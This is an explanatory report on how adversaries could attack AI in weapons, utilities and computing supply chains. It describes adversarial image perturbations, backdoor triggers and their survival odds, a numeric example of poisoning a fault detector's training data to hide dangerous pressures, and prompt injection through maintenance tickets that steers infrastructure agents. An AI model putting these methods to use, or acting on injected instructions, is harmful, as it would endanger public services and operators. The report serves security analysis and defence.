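Here ∇ loss lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign keeps only the direction, up or down, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. The method makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever makes the model more wrong.

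Tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a recogniser because the image has so many pixels. Suppose a very simple recogniser multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results to get a score for "tank". If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but this is one reason why a model that works well with a noisy camera can still fail against a deliberate pattern.

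In the field, an attacker has to paint the tank or attach something to it, because they can't edit the pixels inside a drone's camera. The pattern must work at many distances and angles, in poor light and under mud. Designers therefore usually confine the pattern to a patch, make it as bold as they like, and optimise it over many simulated views at once.

This calculation requires the model's weights, but an adversary may have something close to them. If a drone maker started from a public model, the adversary can download the same one. The adversary can also recover crashed drones. Patterns designed for one model often fool others, and DARPA's *GARD* notes that attacks need less and less knowledge of the target model. So a maker's choice of supplier can help an attacker even if the supplier is honest and nobody has altered the component.

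| | Supply chain tampering | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The model, its training data or its software | The scene in front of the sensor |
| When | Before delivery, or through an update | During use |
| What the attacker needs | A way into a supplier or its data | A way to alter the scene and, ideally, a similar model to practise on |
| Effect of installing a clean copy of the model | Removes a flaw planted in the model | None, because the clean copy makes the same mistake |

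### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA set up GARD in 2019 because earlier defences worked only against the particular attacks their designers had in mind. GARD aimed to develop defences that would hold against whole classes of attack, including new ones. Much of its public output is tools, such as Armory, a testbed where researchers can run different defences against the same attacks. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that GARD's researchers improved but did not start. According to DARPA (2021), the library covers adversarial examples, data poisoning, attacks that copy a model and attacks that extract information about its training data. DOT&E's website also lists APRICOT, a dataset of photographs of printed patches in real settings.

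In March 2024 a DARPA official announced that the agency had handed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's AI office (DefenseScoop, 2024). GARD's tools let developers compare defences fairly, but they don't show how well a particular drone would perform against an enemy who had studied it.

Researchers have known since 2014 that they could manipulate a model through its inputs, but they have usually tested attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings. DARPA writes in *SABER* that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to AI on the battlefield are therefore still largely unknown. The later SABER programme is meant to assess those risks.

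DARPA's SABER programme is assembling a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team will target self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. The ground vehicles have cameras and lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and the drones have ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the team will have to consider several sensors together. A painted pattern that fools a camera may have no effect on lidar, so these machines are probably harder to fool than a cheap drone with one camera. The team will also get different amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an attacker gains from stealing a design.

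Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other weak points, including the sensors, the data pipeline and the communication links. He told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an adversary might combine attacks on them to do real harm in battle. Some attacks need no knowledge of AI. For example, DOT&E describes a plan to test an autonomous Army transport vehicle against lasers that degrade its lidar.

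No results from SABER appear to be public yet. SABER planned four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and then a similar round with drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the programme in February 2026. If the schedule started then, the drone exercises would end in late 2027.

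### The Army's battlefield network

The best-documented recent case is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's project to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Weapons depend on it because it also carries orders to fire, and in one exercise soldiers used it for 26 live missions with howitzers. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers of the system: the applications that soldiers use, a common store of data with AI services to analyse it, the computers that run both, and the radios and satellite links.

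Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for a prototype battlefield communication system, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners, and had a version working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, Chiulli based that rating on the likelihood of an adversary gaining lasting, undetectable access.

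Any authorised user of the Army's NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. It also hosted applications from other companies that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others still under review had more than 200 vulnerabilities each. Chiulli wrote of the software as a whole that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure", and also complained in the memo of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

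The figure of more than 200 needs some caution, because scanners typically report known flaws in every package an application includes, even in code it never runs, and the Army had not yet assessed these flaws. The 25 high-severity flaws are more worrying. But neither count measures the danger, since one flaw is enough if an attacker can reach it.

There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the weaknesses the memo reported. The lack of evidence is a little less reassuring because, without logs, the Army would have had trouble detecting misuse by someone with a valid account.

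Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not contradict the memo's findings about other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that the memo had helped the Army rank and fix the flaws. Garciga thought that only one application still had vulnerabilities, and the companies had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, according to The Sunday Guardian.

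These replies are plausible, since a prototype is expected to have faults and the memo is evidence that someone was checking for them. The memo also shows that the platform had reached field tests before the Army had assessed all the software on it.

By the summer of 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that the Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Security teams keep scanning the software afterwards. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

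This is a large improvement on what Chiulli described, at least on paper. Such checks are best at finding known flaws in code and spotting programs that behave oddly, such as by contacting an unfamiliar server. A recogniser that mislabels certain tanks would have no known code flaw and would show no odd behaviour of that kind.

In a May 2026 exercise, the Army also tested the system against cyber and electronic attacks based on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The Army has not published how well the system held up. GAO found that after an earlier exercise, which ended in February, the Army's testers left for later events a review of vulnerabilities and of the system's ability to survive new threats. The Army plans to keep accepting proposals for new commercial technology for two years, so reviewers will have more to examine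 than the current 40 applications.

In July 2026 the Army declared NGC2 ready for wider use. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* quotes the argument that the biggest risk to national security is moving too slowly. Chiulli had warned of the opposite ten months earlier. *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Army has asked for $4 billion for the 2027 financial year and hopes to equip two or three divisions a year.

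NGC2 is good evidence that the owner of a modern command system can add suppliers faster than it can check them. The published parts of the memo concern permissions, missing logs and unchecked outside software. A system without AI could have had the same faults, so NGC2 is not evidence of attacks on AI models.

### When a whole fleet shares a component

Forty applications can form 780 pairs, and engineers could not check that many separate connections. A common data layer reduces the number of connections to 40, one for each application. In June 2026 the Army chose a single data layer, led by Anduril, for two divisions that had been testing rival prototypes. One data layer is easier to inspect than two, but a flaw in it would now affect both divisions.

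A calculation shows what an army risks by using the same component in many weapons. Suppose it has 100 drones, and on any mission each has an independent 2% chance of failing, for example because of a loose wire. The expected loss is 100 × 0.02, or 2 drones. If the drones instead never fail individually but all run the same model, which has a 2% chance of failing in every drone at once, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100, again 2 drones. The third column of results is for an army that buys two different models, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, and puts each in 50 drones.

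| | Separate failures | One shared model | Two models, 50 drones each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 drones | 2 drones | 2 drones |
| Chance of losing none | 13% | 98% | 96% |
| Chance of losing 10 or more | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 |

The fleet with the shared model loses no drones on most missions, while the fleet whose drones fail independently loses at least one on 87% of its missions. A commander who judged by experience would therefore prefer the shared model until every drone failed at once. Spare drones help with faults like loose wires, but not with a failure of the shared model, because the spares run the same model.

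Splitting a fleet of 100 drones evenly between two AI models makes losing every drone much less likely, but it doubles the chance of losing at least half of them. This is worthwhile if 50 drones can still do the job, but it works only if the two models fail independently. If both suppliers retrained the same public model, their versions may have inherited the same flaw, and a painted pattern that fools one may fool the other.

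The calculation is for random failures, which could happen on a day when little is at stake. An adversary who controlled the shared model would try to make it fail when the fleet was needed most. The 2% would then be the chance that the adversary has such control, and a failure would do far more harm than an average lost mission. This is the best reason to take supply chain attacks on weapons seriously even if they are unlikely.

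### Isolation, timing and cheaper attacks

Many weapons have no permanent network connection, and this isolation prevents a good deal. A drone without a radio link can't send stolen footage home or receive a command to misbehave. But its software and model weights still come from outside, and a tampered component gets in with them, as a foreign-made part can. According to the reporter Lygaas, the 2018 audit describes one weapon that kept out remote users but not insiders. A supplier's component is like an insider because it is already in the weapon. Isolation is therefore a much better defence against spying and remote control than against behaviour an attacker planted in advance. Projects like NGC2 are also making isolation less common.

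Timing is a more serious difficulty for the attacker, because using a backdoor with a visible trigger produces the data needed to remove it. If the trigger is a marking on a tank, the attacking army has to paint it on its vehicles, so many soldiers will know about it. The other side may notice that its drones keep missing the marked tanks. It will also have footage of them, and once its annotators label those tanks correctly, the next retraining may remove the backdoor.

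A date or a place would be a more convenient trigger than something in the image, but a recogniser that receives only images has no data on either. To use one, the attacker would have to tamper with the software around the model, which reviewers can read. An attacker who controls the update server can choose more freely when to attack, but only if the units install the update in time.

The attacker can't rehearse on the real target. Suppose, as an invented example, that a backdoor has a 50% chance of surviving the manufacturer's retraining, a 90% chance of surviving compression for a small chip, an 80% chance of passing the buyer's tests and a 70% chance of working on a muddy tank at dusk. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the backdoor has about a 25% chance of working. An army might welcome that as a bonus, but it is unlikely to plan an offensive that depends on it.

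Jamming a drone's link is usually cheaper than attacking its recogniser, and it needs no spies. But a jammer covers a limited area and gives away its position by transmitting. More importantly, a drone with its own recogniser can finish an attack after losing its link. As such drones spread, jamming will become less useful, and an adversary will have more reason to attack the recogniser.

Decoys, smoke and camouflage work against AI that recognises targets. An adversarial pattern may also work. It costs little more than paint, and soldiers can improve it by trial and error. An army at the front would probably try all of these before tampering with a supplier.

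A supply chain attack makes more sense for an adversary that wants to disable many weapons at once, or to prepare before a war in places where it has no troops. The effort required also depends on what access the adversary already has. Breaking into a drone maker only to plant a backdoor would be a long and uncertain operation. An intelligence service already inside the company to steal its designs would have much less extra work to do, though tampering would put its access at risk.

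## How does AI change the ways critical infrastructure can be attacked?

AI gives attackers extra routes into power grids, waterworks and transport systems, through the data the models learn from and the companies that update those models. None of the state-linked attacks on American utilities that investigators have described is known to have used these routes. The attackers got in through older weaknesses, such as pump controllers connected to the internet with their default passwords.

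### What AI does in a utility

A waterworks or power station has several layers of computers. The layer closest to the equipment consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read the sensors, start pumps and open valves. The layers above it are, in order, the screens operators use to watch and adjust the process, the servers that store years of readings, and the office network. The December 2025 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and seven other agencies lists established and possible uses of AI in these layers. Models that make predictions from sensor data usually run near the equipment, while language models usually run on the office network.

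| Use | Example | Advises or acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicting changes in a grid's frequency or a town's demand for water | Advises, unless other software follows the forecast automatically |
| Fault detection | Warning that a generator is likely to fail | Advises |
| Intrusion detection | Reporting unusual network traffic | Advises, unless it can also block connections |
| Operator assistants | Recommending a setting | Advises |
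| Models inside a PLC | Balancing loads or keeping a process in a safe state | Can act on equipment |
| AI agents | Carrying out a task across several programs | Can act if they have the credentials |

Transport, which the guidance barely covers, has the same division between models that only advise, such as one that predicts when a train's brakes will wear out, and models that act, such as one that changes traffic lights.

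Bad advice can still do damage, though more slowly. If a tampered model keeps reporting that a generator is healthy, engineers may put off repairs until the generator breaks down. The guidance also warns that staff who rely on AI may miss what the AI misses and forget how to run the plant by hand.

### Volt Typhoon

The Chinese group Volt Typhoon is the best-known case of a state preparing to disrupt infrastructure. In February 2024, US agencies confirmed that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories (Transportation Security Administration, 2024). The hackers had kept access to some targets for five years (TechTarget, *CISA: Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years*).

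The group is hard to notice because it "lives off the land", using tools already on the victim's computers instead of installing malware. CISA (2024) and its partners judged that it was positioning itself on office networks so that it could disrupt or destroy infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Investigators confirmed the intrusions but inferred their purpose. The inference is reasonable because a water utility has few secrets that would justify staying in its network for years.

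### Iranian attacks on controllers

Iranian hackers have gone further by altering working equipment. In late 2023 the group CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices in the United States and replaced the programs on controllers. At a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the devices displayed anti-Israel messages.

A more dangerous campaign began by March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the hackers found controllers anyone could reach over the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the control programs, then changed or deleted parts of them. At one site, they kept the instructions that ran downstream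 equipment but added others that overrode its safe operating limits. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns and falsified the readings on operators' screens. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The FBI (2026) soon had reports from utilities in at least seven states. The attackers locked operators out of exposed controllers by changing their network addresses and passwords, according to *Federal Agencies Alert Water Systems to Protect Against Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from the Association of California Water Agencies (ACWA).

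In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant. For a time, the town had only the water in its tower, Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected Minnesota utilities kept running by hand.

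Responsibility for the July attacks is less certain. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was the likely culprit, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but by 12 August the government had not officially blamed anyone. *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (Schneier, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota's incompetence. Investigators also considered whether someone had imitated Iranian methods to inflame the conflict, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems*. Locking operators out is cruder than quietly rewriting safety limits, so the attackers could have been a different group or the same one in a hurry.

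Later research makes a long Iranian effort more plausible, though it doesn't settle who was behind the July attacks. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months preparing to tamper with several makes of controller, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Every month between March and June 2026, the group added the software for another type of industrial equipment to one of its servers. Its targets included American water utilities and Britain's energy sector.

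No published account of Volt Typhoon or these Iranian campaigns mentions an AI component in a victim's system. The clearest use of AI was by attackers. In August 2026, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that hackers were using AI to write scripts that break into Siemens controllers. The scripts use a free programming library, pose as monitoring tools and can read or change a controller's memory. The NSA thinks the hackers were probably studying their targets in preparation for disruption, but does not say who they were. Writing such scripts used to require specialist knowledge, so AI probably lets more people attack equipment such as pumps.

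### The routes that AI adds

A supplier that retrains a plant's AI model needs data from the plant, and may want a permanent connection to collect it and deliver updates. Some industrial devices with built-in AI need the internet to work. An attacker who takes over the supplier could use these connections to reach many utilities at once, much as one poisoned software package can reach many programmers. The NSA warns that utilities may not realise that a contractor's remote access has exposed their controllers.

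Criminals have already come close to using this route, without any AI. In late July 2026 somebody broke into Micro-Comm, a Kansas company that makes controllers for wastewater plants and can connect to its devices remotely. A ransomware group called Barracuda claimed responsibility and published what it said were nearly 850,000 of the company's files. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*, the breach was apparently separate from the suspected Iranian campaign, and Micro-Comm said the files contained neither passwords nor data about its remote access. No water plant is known to have been harmed, but a list of the files mentions product diagrams and specific customers, including a US military facility, and this information could help a later attacker.

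Another route is through the stored sensor readings from which a model learns what is normal. Suppose a fault detector learns from a year of hourly pressure readings, with an average of 5.0 bar and a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 0.1. It raises an alarm when

reading > average + 3 × standard deviation

so the limit is 5.3 bar. An attacker changes 5% of the stored readings, about 438 of 8,760, to values around 6 bar. The average rises only to 5.05, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.24. After the next retraining, the limit is about 5.8 bar, and a dangerous 5.7 would no longer cause an alarm.

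These numbers are invented, and an engineer who plotted the readings would see the forgeries immediately. Changing the records also doesn't raise the pressure in the pipes, so the attacker would need a second point of access to do that. A mechanical relief valve would still open at its usual pressure, because it doesn't learn from data. Stealing the stored readings could also help an attacker plan more precise damage.

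Someone who tampered with an intrusion detector's model could train it to ignore connections from one address or commands in a certain order. This is possible in principle, since the testers in the TrojAI contests planted backdoors in models that classify network traffic. But compromising a detector doesn't give an attacker access to the network, and there are easier ways to avoid detection. CyberAv3ngers used genuine engineering software, so its traffic resembled an engineer's. In one scan in November 2025, it spread 4,423 probes across 16 organisations in random order to stay below detectors' alarm thresholds.

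An AI agent with a controller's password is riskier, because the attacker may not have to tamper with anything beforehand. It may be enough to hide instructions in a maintenance ticket or a supplier's manual, which is known as prompt injection. An agent that only summarises tickets would produce a bad summary, but one that can also change settings might carry out the instructions. McLaughlin reports that DARPA is funding a project to train AI agents to defend water systems in real time. If such an agent can disconnect a pump without asking permission, an attacker might be able to trick it into doing so, but requiring permission may make it too slow to defend the system.

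### From the supplier to the pump

Suppose a small town's water utility buys software that forecasts demand and schedules the pump that fills the water tower. The supplier retrains the model every month and sends it over a remote connection. A hostile state breaks into the supplier and plants a backdoor that makes the model forecast almost no demand on a chosen date. A date is a practical trigger because a demand forecaster, unlike the drone recogniser, needs the date as an input.

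| Stage | What happens | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Attackers change the model | A person: an engineer notices a release that nobody authorised |
| Update | The utility receives the new model | A person: an operator tests it first, though it behaves normally on other dates |
| Forecast | On the chosen date, the model recommends leaving the pump off | A person: if the software only advises, an operator can see that the forecast is absurd |
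| Controller | The software sends the command itself | A separate safety system: a float switch, wired directly to the pump, starts it when the tower gets low |
| Tower | The water level falls | A physical limit: the stored water gives the town several hours |
| Town | Taps would soon run dry | A person: a worker starts the pump by hand |

Suppose the tower holds 1,000 cubic metres, is 90% full when the pump stops, and loses 60 cubic metres an hour. It would empty in 15 hours. If the float switch restarts the pump at 40% full, it does so after a little over eight hours. If the switch fails but an alarm sounds at that level, workers still have more than six hours before the tower empties, compared with the roughly two hours Braham needed.

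The attack becomes much more serious if these safeguards depend on the same controller. An attacker who can rewrite the controller's program can silence the alarm and make the screen show a full tower, much as the Iranian hackers falsified other readings. The float switch would still work if its wiring bypassed the controller, and so would a gauge on the tower itself if someone checked it. But an attacker who can rewrite the program wouldn't need the AI model.

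A tower also doesn't protect against damage that happens quickly. Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, told McLaughlin that hackers could burst a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate. A person might not react in time, so the protection has to be automatic, such as a timer that prevents a pump from restarting too soon. Power grids leave even less time to react, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. They rely on relays that disconnect equipment automatically, and a model that controlled those relays would be far more dangerous than one that schedules a town's pump.

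An adversary that went through the supplier could turn off pumps in 200 towns on the same day, perhaps to distract the government from a war elsewhere. For now there seems to be little reason to do this, since the July attackers reached utilities in seven states without going through a supplier. There would be more reason if utilities took their controllers off the internet, as the FBI advises, but kept a connection open for the company that updates their AI.

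Disrupting water could also affect the armed forces. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, told McLaughlin that Iran wanted to show it could cut off water to military sites and data centres. This is his interpretation of the attackers' motive, and neither he nor the published notices describe a base that lost its water supply.

### What the agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance sets out four principles for operators. The first is to understand the risks particular to AI, and the second is to consider whether an established tool would do instead. The third is to make named people responsible for the AI and test it away from live equipment. The fourth is to keep it under human oversight and have a safe way to continue operating when it fails.

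The guidance's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises operators to limit AI's control of equipment when no person is involved. It favors designs that send data out of the control network over those that give an AI system lasting access to it. Such designs would block the most direct route from a supplier to a pump, but the supplier could still send back a bad forecast.

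The guidance also tells operators to demand that suppliers disclose which AI features a product contains and where they host the models, and report any sign that the AI gives improper advice. Operators should be able to switch AI features off, and they can refuse to let a supplier train on their data. They should ask whether the product can work on site, without continuous access to the supplier's cloud.

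All of this is voluntary. A large power company may be able to negotiate such terms, but Hughes is one of only two water and wastewater operators in his town. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and many small ones will probably accept whatever contract the supplier offers. Some operators avoid the problem. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote monitoring technology out of his system because he lacked the time, money and expertise to secure it.

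The guidance also covers accidents better than sabotage. Its worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. An attacker would rather the model miss a failure. The agencies acknowledge that most international technical standards for AI are designed for office systems, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

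Later official advice has focused on controllers rather than AI. The FBI, in a July update, and the NSA, in an August advisory, told operators to take controllers off the internet, install security fixes and check for unauthorised changes to control programs. On 28 July 2026, Australia and CISA also published guidance on isolating vital systems during an attack or a period of increased threat, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Cyberattack downs more than 30 water utilities simultaneously* (2026). A utility whose AI runs in a supplier's cloud would lose the AI when it isolated its systems, so before relying on isolation it should disconnect the AI on a quiet day and check whether its staff can still run the plant.

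## Can an adversary reach the chips, data centres and model weights?

An adversary can reach data centres. In 2026 Iranian drones disabled Amazon facilities in two Gulf states, and some of the data there was permanently lost. The evidence on chips and model weights is weaker. Laboratories report that rival companies have copied their models by sending them huge numbers of queries, but nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a leading laboratory's weights or hidden a malicious change in an AI chip.

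### How someone could alter a chip

Chip designers usually license some ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory controllers, and arrange them with another company's design software. A dishonest supplier could add circuitry to a block and have it stay inactive until it receives a particular value. The factory that makes the chip could also change the finished layout without telling the designer. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a working processor with this kind of change. They added a tiny component that gained a little electric charge whenever a program performed a certain unusual operation. After enough repetitions, the charge tripped a switch that gave the program full control.

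Other companies then package the chip, solder it onto a circuit board and load its firmware. From this stage on, an attacker doesn't need to understand the chip's design, because adding a part to the board or replacing the firmware may be enough. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2014 describe American spies opening boxes of network equipment bound for foreign customers, installing surveillance implants and sending the boxes on. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers diverting the servers to China.

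A hidden circuit is hard to find because there is so much to search. A leading AI chip has about 200 billion transistors, and a malicious circuit might need only a few hundred. If the circuit is triggered by a single 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possible triggers, and a tester trying a billion a second would need up to 585 years to find the right one.

Photographing the circuits works better, but the inspector has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. In 2023 German researchers did this to four chips and compared the pictures with the design files, in which they had planted 40 small mismatches. They found 37, and the three they missed were all in the most modern chip, which was still several generations older than the chips in AI servers. The comparison also requires the design files, which a drone maker that buys finished chips would not have.

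An attacker can also alter only some of the chips. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 are altered and the buyer destroys 20 to inspect them, there is about an 82% chance that all 20 are clean.

Altering a chip to change an AI system's answers would be harder than altering it to cause a failure. A chip running a model that recognises objects carries out billions of multiplications a second, and nothing in its circuits marks which ones concern a tank. Amgain and colleagues dealt with this problem by altering the model as well. On its own, an altered chip is better suited to leaking a key or shutting down on command.

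### Accusations without a device to examine

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards that subcontractors in China made for Supermicro, an American company. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report, the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them, and investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, which counts heavily against the story, because thousands of server owners had a reason to look for an extra chip and anyone who found one could have photographed it.

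China has made a similar accusation against an American company. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, and raised the possibility that it could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had a commercial motive, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The worry had some basis, though, because members of the US Congress had proposed making exported AI chips report their location, and neither Chinese nor American buyers can inspect a chip's 80 billion transistors.

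Reports of undocumented radios in Chinese equipment are harder to judge. *Major Concerns About Microelectronics* (Annett, Hanson and Giordano, 2025) discusses communication devices found in Chinese solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for the grid. It calls the devices effectively a "latent kill switch" and argues that adversaries are certain to exploit microelectronics eventually. A hidden radio could let someone bypass a firewall and turn the inverter off, but the essay names no manufacturer and describes no case of anyone using such a device to do harm. An undocumented radio could also be a maintenance feature, and finding one doesn't establish anyone's intent.

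### Foreign parts and sabotaged parts

Dependence on foreign parts is much easier to document than tampering, and people sometimes present dependence as evidence of tampering. Hamiltonian Journal's *Shadow of the Armored Dragon*, an essay on American defence supply chains, recounts that in 2022 the Pentagon found Chinese cobalt and samarium in the F-35 fighter's turbomachine, an engine component that Honeywell makes. The Pentagon suspended deliveries while it investigated, and resumed them after concluding that the metals posed no security threat.

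The F-35 case involved a piece of metal, which can't hide a program or receive a command. The case is evidence that the Pentagon did not know where its suppliers' suppliers bought their materials, and that China could cut off something the aircraft needs. According to the essay, the United States depends on foreign sources for 24 of the 50 minerals it classes as critical.

The essay also describes a real case of sabotage. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had bought for its members exploded, and many of its hand-held radios exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people and injured thousands, including civilians. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices, and Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing, according to Reuters.

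Israel's sabotage of Hezbollah's pagers shows that a state can tamper with a shipment and keep the secret for months, but it doesn't prove that a state could do the same to an AI chip, because the saboteurs needed space for explosives rather than control over the pager's electronics. Hezbollah was also an unusually convenient target. It was ordering for its own members, so Israel knew who would carry the pagers, and Israel sold them through front companies rather than infiltrating an honest supplier. An army that orders processors from a long-established manufacturer is harder to trick this way, but a drone workshop that buys cheap cameras and circuit boards through unfamiliar middlemen is closer to Hezbollah's position.

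For advanced AI chips, dependence is the better-documented danger. Brackett notes that advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips together, is now a bottleneck along with chipmaking itself. Wars can also interrupt supplies. Morales reports in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* that the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 held up helium and aluminium, which chip factories need.

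### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that efforts to put out the fires caused water damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

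Amazon sells computing by region and divides each region into at least three zones. The zones are some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of one another, so that data can pass between them quickly. If a fire closes one zone, the others take over its work. For example, if three zones each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can cover for it by running at 90%. If two fail, the last would have to run at 180%, so much of the work stops.

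The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Customers lost the use of rented servers, storage and databases. Three of the UAE's main banks and the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan reported serious outages, and the ride and food delivery app Careem went down. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, but some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not, because the law required them to keep their data in the country.

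The attacks continued, and Amazon's Bahrain region suffered another disruption in late March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Morales reports that Amazon described several zones as "hard down" in an internal memo, with no date for their return, and that Iran also struck an Oracle data centre. By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them, including one in Iran, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

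In July Iran said it had "destroyed" Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Amazon declined to comment, and its status page did not confirm the strike, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports that the attack had no visible effect on customers because Amazon had moved them elsewhere long before.

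In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline too. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

### Did the strikes affect any armed forces?

Iran gave a military reason for the attacks. Its Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy, although destroying a server does not reveal what it was used for. In July Iran said it had struck the site because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence.

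Amazon does work for the Pentagon, but nobody outside the two organisations has shown that the damaged buildings were used for it. When a reporter asked about military work there, Amazon did not answer directly and the Pentagon did not immediately reply, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, argues that the line between commercial and military computing has largely vanished. He notes that the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran.

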